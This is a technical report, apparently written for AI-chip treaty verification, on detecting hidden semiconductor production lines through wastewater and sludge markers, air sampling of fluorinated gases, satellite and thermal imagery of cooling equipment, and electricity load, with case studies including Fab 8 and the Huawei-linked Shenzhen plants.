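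A hidden line might discharge 500 cubic metres a day with 500 nanograms of listed PFAS per litre, close to the levels at the American fabs. If the host plant discharges another 10,000 cubic metres a day, the line would add about 24 nanograms per litre at the plant's outlet. At a shared treatment works with a flow the size of Hsinchu's, it would add 2.4. *Distribution and variability of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFASs)* (2025) found 10.5 to 46.8 nanograms per litre at treatment works in Kaohsiung that handle domestic sewage. Ordinary variation would therefore hide the line at the shared works and might hide it at the host's outlet.

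An unusual compound could still be detectable after much more dilution. The Taiwanese team had earlier found 883 to 482,000 nanograms of FBSE per litre in semiconductor wastewater. At those concentrations, the same line would add 4 to 2,300 nanograms per litre to a flow the size of Hsinchu's. The lower amount would be hard to detect, but the upper one would be obvious.

Treatment removes some markers and leaves others. Bacteria can break TMAH down into ammonia, which many other sources also release. *Effect of Influent TMAH Concentration on the Effluent Quality*, a thesis on a science park's treatment works, found that the works removed more than 80% of the TMAH when the water contained little anionic surfactant, but only 30% when it contained more. TMAH could therefore rise downstream because the bacteria were breaking down less of it, even if no plant had started making chips.

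The operator's own treatment can remove even more. TSMC's *12-inch Fabs Achieve TMAH Concentration Reduction Target of 2019* gives an average of less than 8 milligrams of TMAH per litre in wastewater from the company's 300 mm fabs. A hidden line's operator could install similar equipment but would then have to dispose of what the equipment collected.

Recycling can make the markers easier or harder to detect. LG Water Solutions' *Reclaiming Clean Water from Optoelectronic Manufacturing Wastewater* (2021), a vendor's case study, describes a Taiwanese LCD maker that recycles 91% of its process water. The plant's reverse-osmosis membranes recover 75 to 78% of the water that reaches them, so the rejected water contains up to about four times the original concentration of anything the membranes block. If a plant sends that concentrate to the sewer, the markers are easier to detect. This plant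 instead follows a "zero liquid discharge" design, which would leave no wastewater to sample outside the site.

### Sludge and hauled waste

Hsu and colleagues found 65.2 milligrams of selenium per kilogram in suspended solids from the science park's effluent, 20 to 60 times as much as in the river sediments. *Liquid Crystal Monomers (LCMs) of Emerging Concern*, a 2025 review by Mohapatra, Jong and colleagues, reports 17 to 225 nanograms of these monomers per gram of sewage sludge, with higher levels in eastern China, near industry and electronic-waste recyclers. Because sludge collects over weeks, it could reveal a release that a single water sample missed.

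TSMC's figures show how much TMAH can leave a fab without entering the sewer. Its Nanjing site captures TMAH on resin and washes it off as tetramethylammonium chloride. TSMC raised the concentration of this waste liquid from 10% to 12.3%, and the site produced 387 tonnes less of it a year. If the higher concentration explains the whole reduction, the site had been producing about 2,070 tonnes of liquid a year, containing the equivalent of roughly 170 tonnes of TMAH. A fab discharging as much water as the forecast for TSMC Arizona's first phase, with 8 milligrams of TMAH per litre, would send only about 42 tonnes a year to the sewer.

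None of these measurements tracks a marker through one fab's wastewater, sludge and hauled waste. To account for all of a marker at a suspect plant, an inspector would have to sample all three and check the tanker records for any waste that left unsampled.

### Identifying a plant from an unlabelled sample

All of these studies sampled plants or rivers that the researchers already knew, and there may be no published attempt to identify a plant's product from an unlabelled sample. Chen's 2004 thesis, *Analysis of effluents from high technology industry in Hsinchu Science Park*, has the kind of collection such a test would need, with 434 water samples, some of them from 24 factories. It derives metal fingerprints for the semiconductor, optoelectronic and biotechnology industries. Chen also repeated part of the analysis without one factory whose discharge was abnormal. An inspector couldn't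 exclude such a factory, because the abnormal discharge might come from a hidden production line.

A fair test would give a laboratory coded samples from logic, memory, display, solar and LED plants that it hadn't seen before. Some should be mixtures, such as 5% logic wastewater in 95% display wastewater. The laboratory would name the products, and the organisers would count missed logic lines and false alarms. They should repeat the test with treated water, because the operator of a hidden line would probably treat its waste before discharging it to the sewer.

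## What air samples reveal, from one plume to a whole region

Fluorinated gases that get past a plant's abatement units go into the air, whereas an operator can store wastewater and truck it away. CF4, NF3 and SF6 last for centuries or longer in the atmosphere, so a station hundreds of kilometres away, even in another country, can still detect them. Its measurements can help estimate a region's emissions but can't isolate those of a single fab. Samples taken within a few kilometres of a plant can show which gases that plant emits.

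### How the Gosan station traces gases to their source

The Gosan station stands on a 72-metre cliff at the south-western tip of South Korea's Jeju Island, about 500 km from Shanghai. Over a year, air reaches it from every direction, including from the most industrial parts of East Asia. Its instrument, called a Medusa, samples the air every 130 minutes. It traps the trace gases at a very low temperature, separates them and identifies them with a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecular fragments by mass. Operators measure a reference gas before and after each sample to correct for instrument drift.

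Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, used these measurements to make the first estimates of this kind for the two gases in the region. For every hour of data, their weather model releases 5,000 imaginary particles at Gosan and follows them backwards for 30 days. Where the particles pass within 40 metres of the ground, a factory could have added gas to the air. The particle tracks give a dilution factor for each area, which is the concentration that a steady release there would cause at Gosan. The problem then becomes a large set of equations:

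y = Hx + residual

In this equation, y lists the measured concentrations, H holds the dilution factors, and x lists the unknown emissions and corrections to the background level. The residual is the difference between the measured and modelled concentrations. A program searches for the non-negative emissions that best fit a year of measurements while staying reasonably close to a starting estimate. Arnold and colleagues gave the starting estimate very little weight because industry data were poor. For NF3, the best global estimate from such data was about 35% of the emissions implied by atmospheric measurements.

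The method puts South Korea's 2015 emissions at 600 ± 70 tonnes of NF3 and 360 ± 110 tonnes of CF4. The CF4 came mainly from the north-west, which has a large display complex at Paju and several large chip fabs. Some of the NF3 appeared to come from the south-east coast, near a plant in Ulsan that makes the gas.

The estimates are much less certain for places farther from Gosan. The estimate for China's NF3 emissions in the same year was 360 ± 1,360 tonnes, which provides almost no information. Arnold and colleagues could conclude only that Taiwan's CF4 emissions were probably below 500 tonnes. The method also showed China's CF4 emissions nearly doubling in 2012, which they consider very likely spurious because global measurements showed no such jump.

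The smallest area the program could treat separately covers about 3,300 square kilometres, enough for dozens of factories. The uncertainty in South Korea's CF4 total equals the reported emissions of 12 plants like GlobalFoundries' Fab 8.

The ratio of NF3 to CF4 in the two South Korean totals differs from Fab 8's. By mass, the country released 1.7 times as much NF3 as CF4, whereas Fab 8 reported 27 times as much CF4 as NF3. Display plants, leaks from the Ulsan works and poor abatement could all contribute to the difference. Fab 8's NF3 figure could also be too low, since it relies on EPA's default values for how well abatement works.

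### NF3 emissions since 2015

*Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* (2024) used measurements from eight stations around the world and found that global emissions rose from 1,930 tonnes in 2015 to 3,380 tonnes in 2021. China, including Taiwan, accounted for about 41% of the increase, South Korea for 19% and Japan for 13%.

Its estimate for South Korea in 2015 is 380 ± 70 tonnes, while Arnold and colleagues found 600 ± 70. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one must be too narrow. Inspectors comparing such an estimate with a country's declared emissions would need to allow for errors of this size before accusing anyone.

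Stations inside China give a better view of that country. Weng, An and colleagues (2024), in *Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021*, used nine of them and found that NF3 emissions rose from 950 to 1,410 tonnes. They identified large sources in the Pearl and Yangtze river deltas and in Hubei province, and suggested that chipmaking contributed there. They also found large emissions in Hebei, Henan and Shandong. Chinese companies make NF3 in all three provinces, so leaks from production may explain part of the result.

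China's NF3 emissions are growing fastest in the south-east. *Emissions of Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases in Southeastern China* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements from the Xichong station in Shenzhen to estimate that emissions there grew by about 40% a year from 2021, reaching 940 tonnes in 2023. Chen and colleagues think the semiconductor industry's growth is the likely cause, but the region also has some of the world's largest display plants, and NF3 alone can't show which industry grew.

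### A ratio for separating smelters from electronics

Aluminium smelters emit much more CF4 than chipmaking does. They release it, along with some C2F6, when a smelting cell runs short of dissolved aluminium oxide. Researchers use the ratio of C2F6 to CF4 to distinguish emissions from the two industries. An, Prinn and colleagues (2024), in *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China*, give the usual ratio as below 0.1 for smelters and above 0.4 for chip and display plants. They found ratios close to 0.1 in western China, where smelting is concentrated, and an average of 0.28 in the east.

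If smelters have a ratio of exactly 0.10 and electronics plants 0.40, a ratio of 0.28 means that electronics produced

(0.28 − 0.10) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 60%

of the CF4 in eastern China. The electronics ratio is uncertain, however. In a preprint from December 2025, Püschel, Vojta and colleagues, in *Global distribution of tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and hexafluoroethane (C2F6) emissions*, give it as 0.40 ± 0.19. At 0.59, the top of that range, the electronics share falls to 37%.

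The ratio may also be out of date. Püschel and colleagues found that South Korea's ratio fell from 0.41 in 2006–2011 to 0.05 in 2018–2023, and they suggest that electronics makers there stopped using C2F6. Fab 8's filing supports this explanation, because its ratio is only 0.009. The method would now assign all of South Korea's CF4 to aluminium smelters, although the country has no active ones. An analyst who used the standard ratios would likewise mistake a modern logic fab for a smelter.

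The ratio treats chips and displays as one industry, so it was not meant to separate them. None of these regional studies can distinguish the two.

Püschel and colleagues combined data from 52 stations to map CF4 and C2F6 emissions worldwide. The smallest cells on their map are one degree on each side, roughly 110 by 85 km in the middle latitudes. In the United States, several cells with high emissions match known fabs on the west coast and in central Texas, but one near Chicago matches no known plant. The map also still shows emissions near Dublin, where an earlier study found that a chipmaker's C2F6 emissions had stopped by 2012. The matches are weaker evidence than they look because the starting estimates probably used industry locations.

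A single fab would barely change the CF4 readings at a distant station. If Fab 8's CF4 spread evenly through a band of air 100 km wide and 1 km deep, moving at 5 metres per second, it would add about 0.16 parts per trillion to a background of about 90. Püschel and colleagues assume an error of at least 2 parts per trillion for each measurement, mostly to allow for faults in the weather model.

### What a dense network found in Germany

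A denser network of stations can narrow the search. In *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues used 22 European sites, eight of them in Germany, to map SF6 emissions from 2020 to 2023. On average, 37% of Germany's emissions came from one area in the south-west, about 130 km on each side. The only factory in Europe that makes and recycles SF6 is in that area.

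Germany's official inventory did not point to this source. It attributed 68% of the country's 2022 emissions to the disposal of old soundproof windows, which should be spread across the large cities. Meixner and colleagues concluded that the inventory overestimates emissions from the windows and probably underestimates leaks from the factory. An arms control agency could use the same approach to look for a large source missing from a country's declarations.

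The network was better at locating the source than at measuring its emissions. Meixner and colleagues estimated that the area emitted 59 ± 16 tonnes in 2020, while a second model that used fewer German stations gave 28 ± 9 tonnes for a similar area. Their model still found the source without data from any German station, but located it less accurately.

Chipmaking would be much harder to find. It accounts for only 3.8% of German SF6 emissions in the inventory. That is three to four tonnes a year from all the country's chip plants, well below the 15-tonne uncertainty in the 2023 national total. A display plant like the one Foxconn designed for Wisconsin would release about 2.3 tonnes, so it could also go unnoticed unless a station were nearby.

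| Study | Gases | Stations | Finest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | CF4, NF3 | 1 | About 3,300 km² in South Korea; much coarser in China |
| *Increases in Global and East Asian Nitrogen Trifluoride (NF3) Emissions* | NF3 | 8 | Countries |
| Weng and colleagues | NF3 | 9 | Provinces and river deltas |
| An and colleagues | CF4, C2F6 | 9 | Provinces; totals for seven regions |
| Chen and colleagues | NF3, SF6, CF4, C2F6, c-C4F8 | 1 | South-eastern China as a whole |
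| Püschel and colleagues | CF4, C2F6 | 52 | Cells of about 110 × 85 km |
| Meixner and colleagues | SF6 | 22 | Cells of about 25 km |

### One kilometre downwind of Fab 8

Close to a plant the gases are far more concentrated, because the plume has had little time to spread. Fab 8's reported 9.09 tonnes of CF4 a year is 0.29 grams a second if the release is steady. Engineers commonly estimate the concentration at ground level, directly downwind, with the Gaussian plume formula:

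C = Q ÷ (π × u × σy × σz) × exp(−H² ÷ 2σz²)

C is the concentration, Q the release rate, u the wind speed and H the height of the plume's centre. The two σ terms describe how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically. For open country under a cloudy sky, standard formulas give 76 metres sideways and 38 metres vertically at a distance of one kilometre. With a wind of 3 metres per second and a release at ground level, the last term equals 1 and the result is

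0.29 ÷ (3.14 × 3 × 76 × 38) = 0.000011 grams per cubic metre.

One part per billion of CF4 equals 3.6 micrograms per cubic metre, so this concentration is about 2.9 parts per billion, roughly 30 times the background of 0.09 parts per billion.

Real exhaust leaves from the roof at some speed. The table therefore also shows a plume whose centre is 50 metres above the ground.

| Weather and distance | Added CF4, ground-level release | Added CF4, plume 50 m up |
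|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, 3 m/s, 300 m | 24 ppb | 0.09 ppb |
| Cloudy, 3 m/s, 1 km | 2.9 ppb | 1.2 ppb |
| Cloudy, 6 m/s, 1 km | 1.5 ppb | 0.6 ppb |
| Sunny afternoon, 3 m/s, 1 km | 0.46 ppb | 0.43 ppb |
| Clear night, 2 m/s, 1 km | 27 ppb | 0.007 ppb |
| Cloudy, 3 m/s, 10 km | 0.10 ppb | 0.09 ppb |

On a clear, calm night, the height of the plume changes the concentration at ground level several thousandfold, because the air hardly mixes and a high plume passes overhead. On a sunny afternoon, the concentration is lower but far more predictable. Height also matters at the fence, where a sample taken 300 metres from the stack could miss a plume that would be obvious a kilometre away.

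The formula assumes flat ground, a steady wind and a steady release. Even when those assumptions roughly hold, its results are often off by a factor of two. It also covers only known sources, which is probably why the predictions for arsenic around Hsinchu were far too low.

The next table gives concentrations at one kilometre for other substances that Fab 8 reported, assuming the first set of conditions and a release at ground level. The last column scales the result to a line starting 1,000 wafers a month. Concentrations are in parts per trillion (thousandths of a part per billion), and the last three background levels are rough estimates.

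| Substance | Background | Added by Fab 8 | Added by a 1,000-wafer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF4 | 90 | 2,900 | 110 |
| NF3 | 3 | 140 | 5 |
| C2F6 | 5 | 17 | 0.6 |
| SF6 | 11 | 1 | 0.04 |
| c-C4F8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| CH3F | Probably below 1 | 17 | 0.6 |
| FC-3283, a heat-transfer fluid | Probably far below 1 | 120 | 4 |

If no other source were nearby, even the small line would more than double the normal levels of CF4 and NF3. The heat-transfer fluid is almost as promising, because its background level should be close to zero. But it can escape in bursts when technicians open a cooling loop, so a single sample could easily miss it.

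Samples this close could also help distinguish chip fabs from display plants, which the regional studies can't do. After the observer subtracts the background, the plume should have the same ratio of NF3 to SF6 as the stack, which was 68 for Fab 8 and 1.2 for the Wisconsin display design. Because Fab 8's figures were calculated rather than measured, an inspectorate should sample air near several known logic fabs before relying on the ratio.

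### Instruments for sampling near a plant

Most published tests near electronics plants use infrared light. An open-path spectrometer sends a beam across a few hundred metres of air and measures which wavelengths the gases absorb. NF3 and SF6 are well suited to this method because they absorb at 9 to 12 micrometres, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb little. Partly for this reason, *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (Seager, Petkowski and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for them on distant planets as signs of industry. However, other fluorinated and chlorinated gases absorb in the same range and can interfere with the measurement.

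Lo, Chang and colleagues (2000), in *Assessment Of The Environmental Air In A Semiconductor Industrial Area*, set up an open-path spectrometer at the downwind fence of a group of chip plants. They detected ammonia, methanol, CF4 and SF6 at about one part per billion or less, which is the range the plume formula predicts for a plant like Fab 8. This only roughly supports the formula, because several plants shared the site and abatement has probably changed a lot since then.

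Portable infrared instruments that draw air into a chamber have been less sensitive. In *Spatial and Temporal Distributions of a Gaseous Pollutant*, Huang, Shih and colleagues (2009) imitated a leak by releasing SF6 at 492 grams an hour inside the clean room of a working fab, and tracked it with three mobile spectrometers that could detect as little as 10 parts per billion. Under the conditions used above, the same release outdoors would add about 0.8 parts per billion a kilometre away, too little for those instruments to detect.

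The position of the beam matters as much as its sensitivity. Tsao, Wu and colleagues (2011, *Efficacy of using multiple open-path Fourier transform infrared (OP-FTIR) spectrometers*) investigated a bad smell at a Taiwanese high-tech park using three beams placed between a chip plant and neighbouring optoelectronics factories. Each beam took 736 five-minute readings over about two and a half days. The odds of detecting ammonia at an odorous level were 7.5 times as high on a beam close to the suspected source as on one farther downwind. A common photoresist solvent appeared on the far beam but not the near one. Tsao and colleagues suggest that gas can leave the stacks fast enough to carry a plume over a nearby beam.

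Infrared cameras are a poor choice for this task, although utilities use them to find SF6 leaks in electrical equipment. To detect a gas, such a camera typically needs about one part per million over a metre of air. At one kilometre, the NF3 across the whole width of Fab 8's plume adds up to about a fortieth of that.

A van carrying a mass spectrometer could cross the plume in about half a minute, but the usual mobile type detects a molecule by attaching a proton to it, and CF4, NF3 and SF6 don't readily accept one. It works well for solvents such as acetone, but display plants also release these, and they are common in city air. *Distribution of volatile organic compounds over a semiconductor Industrial Park in Taiwan* reports 12 to 164 parts per billion of acetone at Hsinchu in 2000–2003.

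Laser analysers in vans can measure ammonia at about one part per billion within seconds. The solar cell plant planned for Zhangjiagang would add about 8 parts per billion a kilometre downwind, so its ammonia would be fairly easy to detect there, unless farms or traffic produced as much. But detecting ammonia would suggest solar or LED production more than logic chip production.

For the fluorinated gases, the most practical method is to fill steel canisters upwind and downwind of the plant and send them to a laboratory. Sharp, a Japanese display maker, developed a cold-trap method for CF4, C2F6, CHF3, NF3 and SF6 and calibrated it from 0.1 to 1,000 parts per billion. This method could therefore detect Fab 8's CF4 and, just barely, its NF3. The Medusa is far more sensitive: it can measure the normal NF3 background of 0.003 parts per billion and distinguish differences of about 0.15% in background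 CF4. It would easily detect the CF4 and NF3 from the 1,000-wafer line.

Laboratories should look for unlisted compounds in air samples, as they should in wastewater. *Identifying an unknown compound in flue gas of semiconductor industry* traced a false signal from an organic vapour analyser at a chip plant to a perfluorocarbon.

### Other sources of the same gases

CF4 from an aluminium smelter can mask a fab's. Püschel and colleagues attribute 81% of global CF4 emissions to aluminium. With world production at about 66 million tonnes of metal a year, that is roughly 190 grams of CF4 per tonne. At that rate, a smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year would release over 90 tonnes of CF4, ten times as much as Fab 8. An observer near a plant can usually rule out a smelter as the source by also measuring NF3, which smelters don't use. Smelters are also easy to spot from above.

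SF6 is harder to interpret because the plant's own substation may leak it. Electrical equipment containing 500 kg of SF6 and leaking 1% a year would release 5 kg, as much as Fab 8 reported from etching. Leaks elsewhere on the grid can also change with the season. Chen and colleagues found that SF6 emissions in south-eastern China peaked in winter, which they linked to electricity demand.

Fluorochemical works can imitate several signatures at once. They make NF3 and SF6 for sale, and c-C4F8 and CHF3 can form as by-products when they make or use the refrigerant HCFC-22. *Inverse Modeling of High Global Warming Potential Perfluorinated Greenhouse Gases*, a conference summary by Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), reports that winter emissions of c-C4F8 were about five times those of spring and autumn, and suggests greater use of HCFC-22 as the reason. Chip fabs run fairly steadily all year, so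 a strong seasonal pattern would suggest another source. CHF3 is of little use at a regional scale. Arnold and colleagues estimate that China released about 10,700 tonnes in 2012, more than 100,000 times what Fab 8 reported for 2024.

Good abatement can make a fab hard to detect. If Fab 8 destroyed 90% of the CF4 it now releases, the concentration a kilometre downwind would fall from 2.9 to 0.29 parts per billion, below what many field instruments could detect. At 99%, it would fall to 0.03. A laboratory with a Medusa could still detect that if the air in the upwind and downwind canisters were otherwise similar.

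Only measurements inside the plant can show how much gas the abatement destroys. EPA (2016) describes December 2008 tests of the abatement on two etching tools that used CF4 and SF6 at IBM's 300 mm fab in East Fishkill, New York. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of a Real-Time Monitoring System*, propose a way to measure CF4 and NF3 continuously in the exhaust of chip and display tools. Inspectors could install such monitors at a declared plant, but an operator hiding a production line would have strong reason to send that line's exhaust through a duct without a monitor.

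## What satellites and grid data reveal about power and cooling

An operator can choose which exhaust ducts get a monitor, but would struggle to hide a plant's cooling towers, which need open air. Transformers and bulk gas tanks usually stand outdoors too, so anyone who buys a satellite image can count all three.

### Utility equipment from above

Most published methods for reading satellite images of power and cooling equipment were developed for AI data centres. According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts can recognise substations, cooling towers and generators in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to make out the fans on air-cooled chillers. The table applies the same approach to a fab. Its error figures are rough estimates and assume the operator has published nothing about the plant.

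| Equipment | Appearance from above | What an analyst can estimate | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | Grey yard with transformers and steel frames, or a plain building | Maximum power supply | Up to a factor of 2 |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans | Heat the plant can remove, and from that its load | A factor of about 1.7 for a fab's load |
| Chillers | Boxes with many small fans if air-cooled; usually indoors if water-cooled | Cooling capacity | A factor of 2, or no estimate if indoors |
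| Nitrogen plant | Tall narrow tower beside storage tanks | Nitrogen supply | A factor of 2 to 3 |
| Tank farm | Circles or capsules, with shadows that give the height | Volume stored, but not the contents | About a third per tank |
| Gas trailers | Long trailers in fixed bays | Most gas on site at one time | Small for the count, large for gas use |
| Exhaust stacks | Round openings in rows on the roof | Flow of exhaust air | A factor of 2 or more |

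Analysts can best estimate a substation's capacity when they know the capacity of a similar one nearby. At xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the local utility had marked one planned substation as 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that another substation of about the same size could also supply 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's later plans. A fab usually has spare transformers, so its substation may be able to supply twice what the plant draws.

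Errors in estimated tank volume come mainly from pixel size. If a tank is 3 metres across and the analyst's measurement of its diameter is off by one 50-centimetre pixel, the calculated volume will be 31% too low or 36% too high. Even an exact volume wouldn't show how fast the plant empties the tank.

Trailer swaps are similarly hard to count from daily images, because suppliers often replace an empty trailer with a full one. The images would show a trailer in the bay whether the swap happened every day or every 11 days.

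The analyst has to guess the air speed in exhaust stacks. A stack 1.5 metres across moves about 64,000 cubic metres an hour at 10 metres per second and twice that at 20. Some of the stacks may also be spares.

Nitrogen plants and rows of acid exhaust stacks help rule out a data centre, which needs neither, but they don't distinguish a logic fab from a display plant. Foxconn's design for its Wisconsin display plant included a nitrogen plant, and any large display plant needs acid exhaust. Images taken before the roof goes on don't distinguish the two either, because both often have a thick clean-room floor with a grid of holes for airflow.

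Equipment counts are more useful when there is a declared number to compare them with. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. Inspectors could likewise check a display plant's towers and stacks against its permits.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates a data centre's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

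computer power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by the computers' power capacity. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

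One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The method isn't usually that accurate. Product specifications suggest that real capacity could be half or double the prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those figures. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

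Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

The estimate of heat capacity should carry over to a fab, because a cooling tower works the same way whatever the source of the heat. The step from heat to power is different. A fab has no PUE, and some of its heat leaves in exhaust air and wastewater. A better formula is

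L = N × c × f ÷ s

where L is the electrical load, N the number of fans, c the capacity per fan, f the share of that capacity in use, and s the heat that the towers remove divided by the electrical load.

Outside air makes s vary with the weather. A fab constantly blows out exhaust and has to replace it with outdoor air that it has cooled and dried. If it replaces a million cubic metres an hour, preparing that air would add about 17 megawatts of heat to the cooling system on a summer day at 33°C and 60% humidity, and none on a cold day. A data centre mostly recirculates its air, so the effect there is small.

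A fab with 12 fans like those in Omaha would have a cooling capacity of 180 megawatts. If it uses 50 to 80% of that capacity and s is between 0.7 and 1.0, its load is between 90 and 206 megawatts. Including Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 as an independent error widens the range to roughly 80 to 230 megawatts. This range includes the 119 megawatts forecast for TSMC's first fab in Arizona and excludes the 33 megawatts of the Zhangjiagang solar plant, but it overlaps the estimate of 220 to 315 megawatts for the Wisconsin display plant.

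A logic line starting 1,000 wafers a month would need 3 to 6 megawatts, at most two-fifths of the cooling capacity of one of these fans. Most large host plants could handle that load without adding a cooling tower.

### Thermal images

Thermal images could reduce the largest uncertainty in this calculation, the share of cooling capacity in use, because they can show which towers are running.

Until recently, the pixels in thermal satellite images were too large to show cooling towers clearly. SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space* gives the resolution of Landsat, the American satellite series, as around 100 metres. A block of towers measuring 12 by 60 metres and 10°C warmer than its surroundings raises the average temperature of a 100-metre pixel by only 0.7°C.

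In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a much sharper thermal satellite. *SatVu*, a specification from the reseller UP42, lists 3.5-metre pixels and daily images of any place on Earth. At that resolution, a 5.5-metre fan covers about two pixels.

Daily coverage can reduce that detail. ESA, the European Space Agency, lists the earlier HotSat-1's resolution as 3.5 metres looking straight down and 6.8 metres at a 45° angle. The satellite needed the 45° angle to take daily images at middle latitudes. Its sensors could distinguish temperature differences of less than 2°C.

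HotSat-2 records a single band of mid-wave infrared light at a time, which makes its readings hard to correct for water vapour in the air. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to measuring sea-surface temperature. The problem matters less when comparing a running cooling tower with an idle one beside it, because the satellite views both through the same air.

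Season and time of day matter more. On a summer afternoon, air might leave a tower at 35°C while a dark roof nearby reaches 60°C, so the running tower would look cool. A winter night gives a clearer contrast unless a cloud of vapour hides the fans, but the cloud is also evidence that the tower is running. *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) showed that images with one-metre pixels could reveal such plumes from large cooling towers. The fan-driven towers at a fab are smaller and would make less obvious plumes.

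In the same paper, Zhang and von Hippel found that Landsat-5 could detect the heated roofs of large gaseous-diffusion plants, which enrich uranium and use enormous amounts of electricity. Bernstein (2001) studied one of these plants, at Portsmouth, Ohio, in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*. He concluded that Landsat images could very likely show whether such a plant was operating, in clear weather and for most of the year.

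Thermal images of a fab's roof would be much less informative about its power use than images of its cooling towers, exhaust stacks and transformers. A clean room stays at about 22°C however much power the tools use. If the outside air is at freezing point and the roof is well insulated, about 7 watts escape through each square metre. This warms the outer surface by about a third of a degree, which is less than the ordinary difference between two roofing materials.

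SatVu's own examples suggest that its images can show whether a site is active. *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (Satellite Evolution, 2025) describes a picture of cooling systems and substations at a bitcoin data centre in Texas. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), HotSat-2 photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. Neither example shows whether an analyst could measure a plant's load or tell one kind of factory from another.

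### The Huawei-linked plants in Shenzhen

The *Financial Times* investigation of three factories in Guanlan shows how far satellite images alone can go in identifying a plant. heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* describes Planet Labs images of the site from 2022 and April 2025. They show that three large industrial complexes were built side by side in about three years.

TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) summarises what the newspaper's sources said about each plant. Huawei was building one plant itself to make 7-nanometre phone and AI processors. SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking machines, ran the second, and SwaySure, a memory maker, ran the third.

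Tsai and Li's sources in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* said the plant identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. SwaySure makes DRAM, so the dispute is about whether the plant makes logic or memory. Anyone enforcing limits on AI processors would need to know which, and the buildings' appearance did not settle it. The South Korean outlet The Elec concluded from its own satellite analysis that SwaySure runs three fabs, one of them reportedly using only SiCarrier's machines.

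Accounts of the same *Financial Times* article also differ on whether the plant was running. TrendForce wrote in May 2025 that Huawei didn't expect full operation for at least a year, while heise wrote that the plant had already started. Thermal images of the cooling towers could help answer this, since a fab in full production has to get rid of a lot of heat, but HotSat-2 wasn't yet in orbit.

Ownership records were also part of the evidence. According to Tsai and Li, a fund backed by the Shenzhen government owns several of the companies, and none of them publicly acknowledges a link to Huawei. Much of the remaining evidence came from people in the industry. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* traces an early list of five plants and their products to a presentation by the American chipmakers' trade association.

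*Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a plan by Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government for another memory fab in Shenzhen. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* gives the fab's planned capacity as 140,000 wafers a month, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed the plans and that Huawei has denied running a network of fabs.

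Images revealed more about connections between buildings. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) combined them with a corporate family tree and identified a covered bridge between two fabs of SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker. An overhead track can carry wafers through the bridge. One of the fabs was under US sanctions, while the other could still import many foreign machines. In Shenzhen, the paper found that a gallium nitride company was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a sanctioned logic maker.

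Patel and colleagues suspected the neighbours would share machines, but the images couldn't show what crossed the bridge or the street. Many factories use bridges for pipes or staff, but a bridge between a display or LED plant and an undeclared building would still be worth asking about.

The Guanlan plants were also easy to find because they were new, very large and already the subject of rumours. Epoch AI similarly finds most data centres through news reports, company announcements and databases. It estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%, although hardly any owners are trying to hide their data centres.

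### Load over time

Logic, display, solar and LED plants all run day and night, so a chart of hourly electricity use would be fairly flat for each. LED plants might be a partial exception, because their MOCVD reactors heat up and cool down with every batch. The hypothetical LED plant has about 190 reactors, which draw about 93 kilowatts each on average. If each reactor's power varies by half its average and the batches start at random times, the total varies by

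50% ÷ √190 = 3.6%,

or about 0.6 megawatts. With only five reactors it would vary by 22%, which an analyst could see in hourly data. Such cycles would suggest crystal growth, but wouldn't rule out a logic line with a steady load running beside the reactors.

Periods when the host plant stops may be more useful. Display and solar makers cut production when prices fall, and the Zhangjiagang plant's planned 8,400 working hours leave 15 days a year for stoppages. A logic line would keep using power through these stoppages because it can't easily stop. Its wafers spend months in process, and some spoil if they wait too long between steps.

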